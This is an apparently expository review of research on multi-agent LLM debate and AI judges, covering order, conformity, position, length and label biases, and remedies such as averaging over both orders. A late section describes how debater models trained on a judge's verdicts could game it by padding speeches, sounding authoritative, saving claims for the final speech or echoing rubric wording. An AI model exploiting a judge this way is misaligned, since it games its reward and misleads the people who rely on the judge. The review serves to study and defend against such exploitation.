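One debate shows how the prompt can work. The question was what determines the dimensions of a machine key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. When asked alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered the diameter of the shaft. In the ordinary debate, two copies of Flash-Lite first answered the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash immediately agreed, and the right answer never came up. With the low-agreeableness prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own answer and criticised theirs, and both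 copies changed their answers in the next round.

Giving the strong model more influence does not always make the group more accurate, as the last row of the table shows. If the weak models switch to its answers too easily, the group loses the weak models' correct answers.

The personality prompt requires the designer to know which model is stronger. A designer who knows this can, more simply, let that model speak first, which gave an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 68.1% for the personality prompt.

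The gain may also depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers tested a shorter prompt, which only named the trait, on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. With a less agreeable strong model, the group scored 74.2%, no better than the 74.4% the same pairing averages over the four benchmarks without any personality prompt.

### Independent answers in a chosen order

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that answers that come later have an advantage. In their main experiment, ten copies of a model first answered each question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers in a set order and answered again, and the group's answer came from this second round.

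The researchers compared the usual order with one that put the copies with the right answers last. They also tested putting the most common answer last, which does not require knowing the right answer. The table shows accuracy for some of the nine models on two kinds of reasoning problem.

| Model and task | Vote without discussion | Usual order | Most shared answer last | Right answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
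| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen-Plus, logic | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

Putting the right answers last raised accuracy by up to 24 points for the smaller models, but by at most 4 for GPT-4o-mini. This shows how strong the order effect is, but the method only works when the right answer is already known. Putting the most common answer last avoids that problem, but its gains were smaller. For Qwen2.5-3B on the logic problems, it reduced the harm from discussion, but a vote without any discussion still did better.

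In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how many later answers it takes to outweigh earlier ones. For each question, they collected 40 right and 40 wrong answers, listed the right ones first, and added wrong ones after them. With 20 wrong answers after the 40 right ones, the group was right only about half the time. When the wrong answers came first, later right answers had a similar advantage. They tested only three questions, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the results show that a late minority can outweigh an early majority.

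### Why both results can be true

The two papers changed different things. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every copy wrote its first answer before reading the others, so the order could only affect how much weight a copy gave each answer it read. In a round-robin debate, the order also affects which answers are given, and the first speaker can win because later speakers adopt its answer and never state their own.

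Both effects can occur in one debate. Suppose two models would disagree if asked separately, and the one that speaks second adopts the first one's answer 60% of the time. In the other 40% of debates, a reader sees both answers and picks the later one 70% of the time. The first speaker's answer then wins 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% of the debates, even though the reader favours the later answer.

Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues used ten copies of one model, and many of the models they tested were small, while *When Order Matters* mixed two models in groups of three. A direct comparison would run the same models twice, once speaking in turn and once answering independently before reading the answers in different orders.

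### A thousand moral dilemmas

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested the same models in both kinds of round. The models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using the posts on which commenters disagreed most. They chose from five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault, that everyone was, and that no one was. A debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds.

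In the synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its first verdict, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did. The reported rates use all 1,000 dilemmas as the denominator, including those on which a pair agreed at once. The last column uses only the dilemmas on which the pair initially disagreed.

| Model | Opponent | Revised its verdict, all dilemmas | Revised its verdict, initial disagreements |
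|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models took turns. In the first round, it agreed with Claude on 66% of the dilemmas when they answered independently, but on nearly 90% when it answered after Claude. It therefore seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in most of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. When Claude answered second, they agreed on only about 40%, so Claude may have moved away from GPT-4.1's verdict.

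Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts to separate the two tendencies. It estimates how much a debating model's odds of giving a verdict rise if it gave the same verdict in the previous round (inertia), and for each other model that has already given that verdict in the current round (conformity).

| Model | Inertia: odds multiplied by | Conformity: odds multiplied by |
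|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 had both the most inertia and the most conformity. It tended to follow others before it had answered and to keep its verdict afterwards, which resembles choice-supportive bias. This may also help explain the first-speaker effect. A strong model that speaks last in a round-robin debate has given its own answer only in the researchers' separate test, so it has not committed to one in the debate before its turn.

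When GPT-4.1 was asked about the same dilemmas again in separate runs without a debate, its verdict differed from its first-round verdict on 13% to 15% of them. It changed its verdict less often than that when an opponent criticized it in a debate. This also suggests that seeing its earlier verdict made it less likely to change its mind, although the separate runs used different instructions.

Not all models conform in this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but each earlier verdict in a round roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give the same verdict.

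In debates among all three main models, the result also depended on the order in which they spoke. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 favoured, that the writer was not at fault. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, at a temperature of 1, so some revisions may be random. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the results do not show whether inertia or conformity leads to better verdicts. Newer models have also replaced the three main ones. Instructions can change how often models revise their verdicts. When the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all three models revised more often, but GPT-4.1 still revised least.

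### Disagreement without a change of mind

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions about politics and society. Models in committees of two or three first chose independently from a list of answers, then replied to each other's arguments. For each reply, they were told to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The replying model also reported how much it agreed with the argument and restated its own choice.

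Tone strongly affected how much agreement the models reported. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read only the arguments and the replies mostly confirmed these reports.

The models' answers to the original questions hardly changed, with 92.2% to 96.6% of the options the same at the end as at the start. In two-member committees, a model switched options in 4% to 5% of its replies. Most of these switches followed a pattern. When one model mildly disagreed and the second reported strong agreement with that objection, the second model switched every time in two kinds of committee, and 55% of the time in committees of models from different families. When the second model reported mild disagreement instead, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

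Qwen3.8-27B's agreement with its own explanations changed somewhat more than its choice of options. Qian asked the model how far it agreed with its earlier explanation, once after a real objection and once after neutral filler of the same length. After the objection, its most likely rating fell from complete to partial agreement in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability it gave to its chosen option stayed close to 1.

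These committees answered before they read anything, which may explain some of their stability. The percentage also depends on how often the members disagreed at first, since a model has little reason to change an answer that the others share. Still, if members rarely change their answers, the final vote will usually match a vote taken before the discussion. A lively discussion of an opinion question is therefore poor evidence that the group has reconsidered anything. On questions with a right answer, a good argument might change more votes.

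### Judges that discuss their verdict

A group can also debate a verdict instead of an answer. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes AI judges more biased. A judge scored two responses to the same prompt. A critic, encouraged to differ from the judge, then commented on the verdict and gave its own. The judge could revise its scores over three rounds, and its last scores decided the result.

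The researchers compared this with a reviewing judge that reads the verdicts of several independent judges, in shuffled order, and then picks one or writes its own. In each arrangement, they changed one feature of the prompt and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. The table shows these consistency rates for GPT-4o-mini on 480 pairs of responses from MT-Bench. In the discussions, GPT-4o-mini was both judge and critic. In the last column, it wrote its own verdict after reading those of four models.

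| Change to the prompt | Alone | After one round of discussion | After three rounds | As reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two responses swap places | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 81.9% |
| The second response becomes longer | 71.6% | 63.7% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| A note says most people prefer one response | 74.6% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| The judge must first reason on its own | 83.5% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 83.7% |

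Consistency fell after the first round for all nine pairings of judge and critic, and later rounds did not restore it. Larger models also became less consistent. With DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic, consistency after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5%.

Discussion made the judges' verdicts less stable. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the rates do not show that the judges leaned more strongly towards one position or longer responses. Some of the drop in consistency could be random, especially with a critic that tries to disagree. Adding only an instruction to reason first, which favours neither response, also lowered consistency by about ten points.

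The reviewing judge did better, but the table shows one of its best results. Across all the settings, it was slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by less than two points. Its consistency was lower when it read only two verdicts and improved when it read more, especially after a swap. When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed all four verdicts, its consistency after the note about majority opinion was 73.1%, compared with 78.3% when it judged alone.

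The critic's own position bias also matters. When the critic was a model altered to remove this bias, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after the order was swapped rose to 83.1% by the third round. Such a critic gives the judge the same advice in either order. It was also a different model from the other critics, so some of the improvement may have another cause.

### Findings that apply to a separate judge

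The advantage of later-listed answers is the finding most likely to carry over to a judged debate, because a judge also reads finished texts in a fixed order and then decides. But the readers in that experiment had already given their own answers, and they compared up to 80 solutions instead of two opposing cases, so a judge may favour a different position.

The first speaker's advantage does not apply when the designer assigns the sides, because a debater that must defend its own answer cannot adopt its opponent's. The advantage could return in protocols where a critic can agree with the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic read the proposer's solution before taking a position, and agreed with it in most debates. Asking the critic to solve the problem first would record its independent answer, but nobody has shown that this would improve the judge's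 verdicts.

Revision rates in these groups are relevant only to a judge that has answered before the debate ends. Such a judge may still revise at a different rate, because a group member defends its answer in front of the group, while a judge is usually told to assess both sides.

The results on discussion among judges apply most directly when several judges decide one debate together. If they speak in turn, those that conform may repeat the first verdict, and the panel will look more unanimous than it is. A designer can avoid this by collecting every verdict before any judge reads another's. The designer can then count the votes or give them to a reviewing judge, and check whether a discussion afterwards corrects more verdicts than it turns from right to wrong.

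## Reducing the effect of order and format

Randomising the order in which a judge sees the two answers requires no extra computation, but it only balances out position bias over many debates. Making individual verdicts more reliable usually requires judging each debate more than once.

### Averaging over both orders

If a judge gives a probability for each answer, we can convert these to the log-odds of the right answer. As in the earlier logistic model, τ is the effect of the arguments and β is the effect of the first position.

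- With the right answer listed first, L₁ = τ + β.
- With the right answer listed second, L₂ = τ − β.

The average of the two log-odds is (L₁ + L₂) / 2 = τ, so the position bias cancels. In the worked example, the log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41 average to 0.90. The bias cancels even if it varies between debates, as long as it is equally strong in both orders of the same debate.

Averaging over both orders does not cancel position bias if the strength of the bias depends on which answer comes first. Let τ be the judge's preference for the right answer without position bias, in log-odds. Let β₁ be the pull toward the first answer when it is right, and β₂ the pull when it is wrong. The average is then τ + (β₁ − β₂) / 2. For example, the pull might be stronger when the first speech is long. If the wrong side wrote more, the values could be τ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 1.4. The log-odds for the right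 answer are then 0.7 and −0.9, which average −0.1, so the judge picks the wrong answer. A judge with a constant bias of 0.8 and a slight preference for the wrong answer would produce the same two numbers, so swapping the order cannot reveal the problem.

Many judges return only a letter. Such a judge picks the same answer in both orders only if the arguments affect its verdict more than position does (|τ| > |β|). Otherwise its two verdicts disagree and average to a tie. For example, with τ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the log-odds of the right answer are 0.7 in one order and −0.3 in the other. Their average, 0.2, favours the right answer, but averaging the letters gives a tie.

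To resolve these ties, Wang and colleagues tested adding up each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picking the outcome with the largest total. With two possible outcomes, this always picks the same winner as averaging log-odds, but it understates the judge's confidence when the bias is strong. If τ = 1 and β = 3, the probabilities of the right answer in the two orders are 0.98 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.55, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

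Adding the probabilities, instead of recording every disagreement as a tie, raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Part of this gain comes from the scoring rule, which counted a tie as wrong when one response was better, so even random guesses would have improved on ties. The test also used pairs of separate responses, not debates.

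Either method needs two readings and access to the judge's probabilities. If the provider does not supply them, the designer can estimate them by sampling several verdicts in each order, which requires running the judge more times.

### Keeping only consistent verdicts

Another option is to accept a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders. In the example of 100 debates, the judge was right both times in 50 and wrong both times in 10. The accepted verdicts are 83% accurate (50 of 60), but the other 40 debates get no verdict.

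The filter identifies unreliable verdicts but does not improve the judge. In each of the other 40 debates, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a verdict in a random order has a 50% chance of being right. Overall accuracy across the two groups is 0.6 × 83.3% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%. The filter is useful if a person or a stronger judge can decide those 40 debates. If they got 32 right, total accuracy would be 82%.

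The ten consistent errors remain after filtering, including any that come from a preference for long or confident speeches. In training, discarding the inconsistent cases would also give debaters less practice on close debates, whose verdicts are the most likely to flip.

### Gains across 50 judges

In the largest comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram (*Opening LLM Judges*, September 2026) had 50 open-weight models compare pairs of answers from eight benchmarks and measured how often each model agreed with human labels. The table shows average agreement with one reading and after averaging over both orders of the answers.

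| Benchmark | One reading | Average of both orders | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 69.0% | 81.5% | 12.5 |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 7.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 6.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 5.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56.4% | 60.8% | 4.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 3.1 |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 2.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 48.3% | 45.6% | −2.7 |
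| Mean | 57.7% | 62.5% | 4.8 |

A second run gave nearly the same means, 57.6% and 62.6%.

Kenton and colleagues found no such gain in debates, but they averaged the accuracy of separate verdicts, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram combined the two readings into one verdict. Combining helps when the combined verdict is right more than half the time in debates where the two readings disagree. If the readings disagree in a share f of debates and the combined verdict is right in a share q of those, accuracy rises by f(q − 0.5). For example, if the readings disagree in 40 of 100 debates, getting 25 of those right would raise accuracy from 70% to 75%.

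On LLMBar, averaging made the judges less accurate. In its adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks better on the surface, and Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had partly hidden a length bias. Suppose a judge leans towards the longer, wrong answer (τ = −0.3) and has a position bias towards the first answer (β = 0.5). It is right only when the right answer comes first, so it scores 50% when the order is random. Averaging over both orders removes the position bias but leaves the preference for the longer answer, so the judge is always wrong.

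The size of the gain may not carry over to judged debates, because all of these tests used separate answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram also took the verdicts from the scores that a model gives to the possible verdict words. Villuri and colleagues found that this method can distort measured position bias when the model would have begun its reply with something other than a verdict word.

### Instructions, repeated votes and changes inside the model

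Telling the judge to ignore length and position doesn't require it to read the debate again. In a smaller comparison of six judges on four of the benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that such an instruction raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%. Averaging over both orders reached 60.0%, and taking the majority of five sampled verdicts reached 58.1%.

In debates, however, similar instructions did not reliably remove bias, either in Kenton and colleagues' experiments or in Liu and colleagues' pilot.

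Repeated votes help in some debates. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 400 questions and found that taking the majority of three votes raised accuracy by four points, which cut errors by 19%. More than three votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy. Since votes taken in the same order have the same position bias, a designer collecting four votes should probably take two in each order.

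A panel of different models can cancel some of the errors that copies of one model share. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a panel of three weaker judges had a flip rate 13% lower than the best of the three when the answers differed clearly in quality, but only 4% lower when they were close. For three stronger judges, the reductions were 7% and 2%. A panel may therefore help least with close cases, where order matters most. This test also used pairs of answers.

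With an open-weight judge, researchers can intervene in the model itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) most responsible for position bias, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads. They also removed the model's internal signal for length, which eliminated the measured length bias but did not bring the verdicts closer to the human labels.

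The researchers had more success with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the human label from the judge's internal activity. Its average accuracy over the eight benchmarks was 69.4%, compared with 62.5% for averaging over both orders. Most of the advantage came from benchmarks where length alone predicted the human label well. A probe also needs labelled examples similar to the cases it will judge. When the researchers trained a probe on seven benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one, it beat the judge's own verdicts on only one of the eight.

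### A rubric written in advance

A judge may change its standards from one pair of answers to the next, for instance by rewarding brevity in one comparison and detail in another. In December 2025, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested a remedy in which the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairings of six answers.

The fixed rubric lowered the flip rate by 16.1%. It also meant that 11.0% fewer verdicts would have to change to give a ranking without contradictions. These are relative reductions, so a flip rate of 40% would fall to about 34%.

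Neither figure measures accuracy. A rubric that favoured the longer answer would also make verdicts more consistent. Among the 13 judges the researchers compared, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. This does not establish that making a given judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

This experiment did not involve debates, and the benefit may be smaller in debates because they usually have only one pair of answers per question. A rubric could still help the judge apply the same standards in both orders. For the *Halcyon*, the judge might use it to check what happened just before the ferry turned and whether the ferry had already withstood the supposed cause. The judge should write the rubric before it reads the speeches, so that neither debater can influence the standards. This adds little work, because the judge can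 use the same rubric for every reading of the debate.

### Labels and length limits

Randomising the labels also takes no extra computation, and it prevents a preference for "B" from always helping the same side. Single verdicts still depend on the label, just as they still depend on position when the order is randomised.

Swapping the answers' labels along with their positions removes the effect of labels without extra readings. If λ is the judge's bias toward the letter A, and answer A is always listed first, the log-odds of the right answer are τ + β + λ in one arrangement and τ − β − λ in the other. Their average is again τ. The designer needs four arrangements only if they want to measure the two biases separately.

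Length limits are harder to set well. If Khan and colleagues' range of 70 to 150 words were narrowed to 90 to 110, one speech could be at most 22% longer than the other, but the program would have to reject more drafts. Cutting every speech off at 100 words takes less computation but might remove the quotation that decides the debate. Khan and colleagues' tournament with different word targets does not show how much length bias remains under a limit.

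A length limit also has no effect on jargon, confident wording or selective quotation. After the debates, the designer should check how often the longer side wins and how often it is right. Mukherjee and Sitaram use a similar check, measuring the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers. In debates with assigned sides and a tight limit, that accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is much higher, a judge could appear accurate by following length alone.

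### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason before it answers costs more because it produces more text, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, most judges became less consistent on clear-cut pairs when they had to answer without an explanation. On close pairs, the effect depended on the model. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, but DeepSeek-V3 was at least as consistent as before.

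Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it a better judge. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained for reasoning. The ordinary model contradicted itself in 20.3% of groups of four responses, and the reasoning model did so in 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics weakened the reasoning model's ability to judge.

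Kenton and colleagues found that their debate judges did no better when they reasoned before answering. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Its accuracy improved when it was trained to give only the letter of the correct answer, but fell when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. These are older models, and newer ones may make better use of reasoning, so a designer would have to test the judge they plan to use with and without reasoning first.

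Reasoning also complicates averaging. Once a judge has written several sentences in favour of A, the probability of the letter "A" is likely to be close to 1, even if the reasoning could easily have favoured B. The designer then has to sample several complete replies in each order to find out how uncertain the judge is.

### A judge with no prior answer

If the designer wants a verdict after every round, a separate copy of the judge can give each one in a new conversation. Each copy reads the debate up to that round but not the earlier verdicts, so those verdicts can't influence its own. For a three-round debate, the copies process 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 rounds of speeches in total instead of three.

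Support for this remedy comes from experiments by Kumaran and colleagues that did not involve debates. Their models overreacted to one-sided opposing advice when the first answer was hidden. A complete transcript may reduce this overreaction because it contains arguments for both answers, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test this.

A fresh copy of a model still has the views it learned in training, and such views probably influenced the judge in Carro and colleagues' subjective debates. A judge from another model family might have different views.

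### Biases that debaters can learn to exploit

When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards and the listing order is randomised, a bias towards one position mostly adds noise to the rewards, because debaters cannot choose where they are listed. This noise slows training.

Suppose two cases are equally strong, and one debater improves its argument enough to add 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. With an unbiased judge, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. With a judge that picks the first of two equal cases 90% of the time, its chance rises from 90% to 91.7% if it goes first and from 10% to 12% if it goes second. Averaged over both positions, its chance rises from 50% to only 51.8%. The better argument still wins more often, but detecting the improvement equally well during training takes nearly eight times as many debates.

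Length differs from speaking order because the debater chooses it. If every 50 extra words add 0.2 to the log-odds whatever they contain, padding a speech from 100 to 150 words raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A better argument could produce the same increase, but padding is usually easier. If both debaters learn to pad, neither gains an advantage, but the judge has to find the evidence in longer speeches. The same applies to an authoritative tone or quotations that look relevant. Randomising the order cannot remove these biases, because a debater can use the same style in every position.

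A debater that knows its label or position may learn to write differently for each, so the designer should keep both out of its prompt, as Khan and colleagues did. Speaking order is harder to hide in sequential debates, where the last speaker can learn to save a claim for the final speech, when nobody can answer it. Debaters can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric by repeating its wording.

Khan and colleagues provide some evidence about debaters whose speeches are selected to please an AI judge. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and GPT-4-Turbo, which later judged the debate, picked the most persuasive one. Its accuracy with these debaters was 76%, compared with 54% in consultancy and 48% without arguments. Across 20 debaters of different strength, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less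 accurate. An opponent therefore seems to limit how much a debater can exploit the judge's weaknesses, at least when speeches have a word limit and quotations are verified.

But choosing among drafts applies much weaker pressure than training does. A trick that appears in one draft in 1,000 will appear in fewer than 2% of batches of 16, whereas training can make it a habit once it has helped win a few debates. Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters on the judge's verdicts, so the rise in accuracy might not continue under such training.

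Mukherjee and Sitaram trained models on a judge's verdicts, though not as debaters. They trained a small model on pairs of LLMBar answers, using either the judge's verdicts or human labels to mark the better answer. On 80 new pairs, the model favoured the answer that people preferred 46.3% of the time after training on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge was more reliable, the figures for a model of the same size were 90.6% and 96.0%. The LLMBar result shows how a judge's systematic error can pass to a model trained on its verdicts, even without a debater that searches for the judge's weaknesses.

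### A test plan with 1,600 judgements

Before relying on a judge, a designer can measure its biases on 200 debates with known answers. The debaters write simultaneously, under a tight length limit, and their prompts do not mention labels or positions. The judge sees each debate in both listing orders and with both assignments of the labels A and B, and judges each combination twice. This gives 200 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 judgements, each in a new conversation. At about 1,500 tokens per prompt, the judge reads 2.4 million tokens.

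The speaking order stays fixed within each debate, but the correct side speaks last in every round in a random half of the debates. The designer should use the temperature planned for later use, because repeats at temperature 0 may hide noise that matters in practice.

The table shows the main results to report, with invented numbers.

| Result | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right verdicts out of 1,600 | 1,120 (70%) |
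| Listing gap | Accuracy with the right answer first, minus accuracy with it second | 608/800 − 512/800 = 12 points |
| Label gap | Accuracy with the right answer labelled A, minus accuracy with it labelled B | 568/800 − 552/800 = 2 points |
| Noise | Changed verdicts in 800 pairs with identical prompts | 80 (10%) |
| Flip rate | Changed verdicts in 800 pairs that differ only in listing order | 200 (25%) |
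| Unanimous debates | Debates in which all eight verdicts agree, and the share of these that are right | 110 of 200, 84% right |

In this example, order affects the verdicts more than labels do. Repeating the same prompt changes 10% of the verdicts and reversing the list changes 25%, so noise alone does not explain the flips. There are also more flips towards the first-listed answer (148) than towards the second (52).

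The eight judgements of one debate are not independent, so the researcher should calculate margins of error from the 200 debates, not the 1,600 judgements. For the listing gap, the researcher subtracts the two accuracies within each debate and then averages the 200 differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40 / √200, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 6.5 to 17.5 points.

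The estimated effect of the last speech is less certain because it comes from comparing two different groups of 100 debates. Its margin of error could be up to 13 points. To measure the effect more precisely, the researcher could also have the AI judge every debate with the speeches reversed, which would double the number of judgements to 3,200.

The report should include the exact model version, the prompts, the temperature, the raw replies and the rule for handling unreadable verdicts. It should also compare the accuracy of a single reading with that of the verdict combined over both orders, to show whether the second reading improves accuracy enough to justify running it.

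The researcher cannot tell from these judgements whether the judge prefers length itself or what the extra words contain. To find out, the researcher can pad one side's speeches in 50 of the debates with sentences that add no evidence, padding the correct side in 25 debates and the incorrect side in the other 25. Judging these debates in the same eight ways takes another 400 judgements. If the padded side wins more often than it did before, the judge has a length bias that debaters could learn to exploit.
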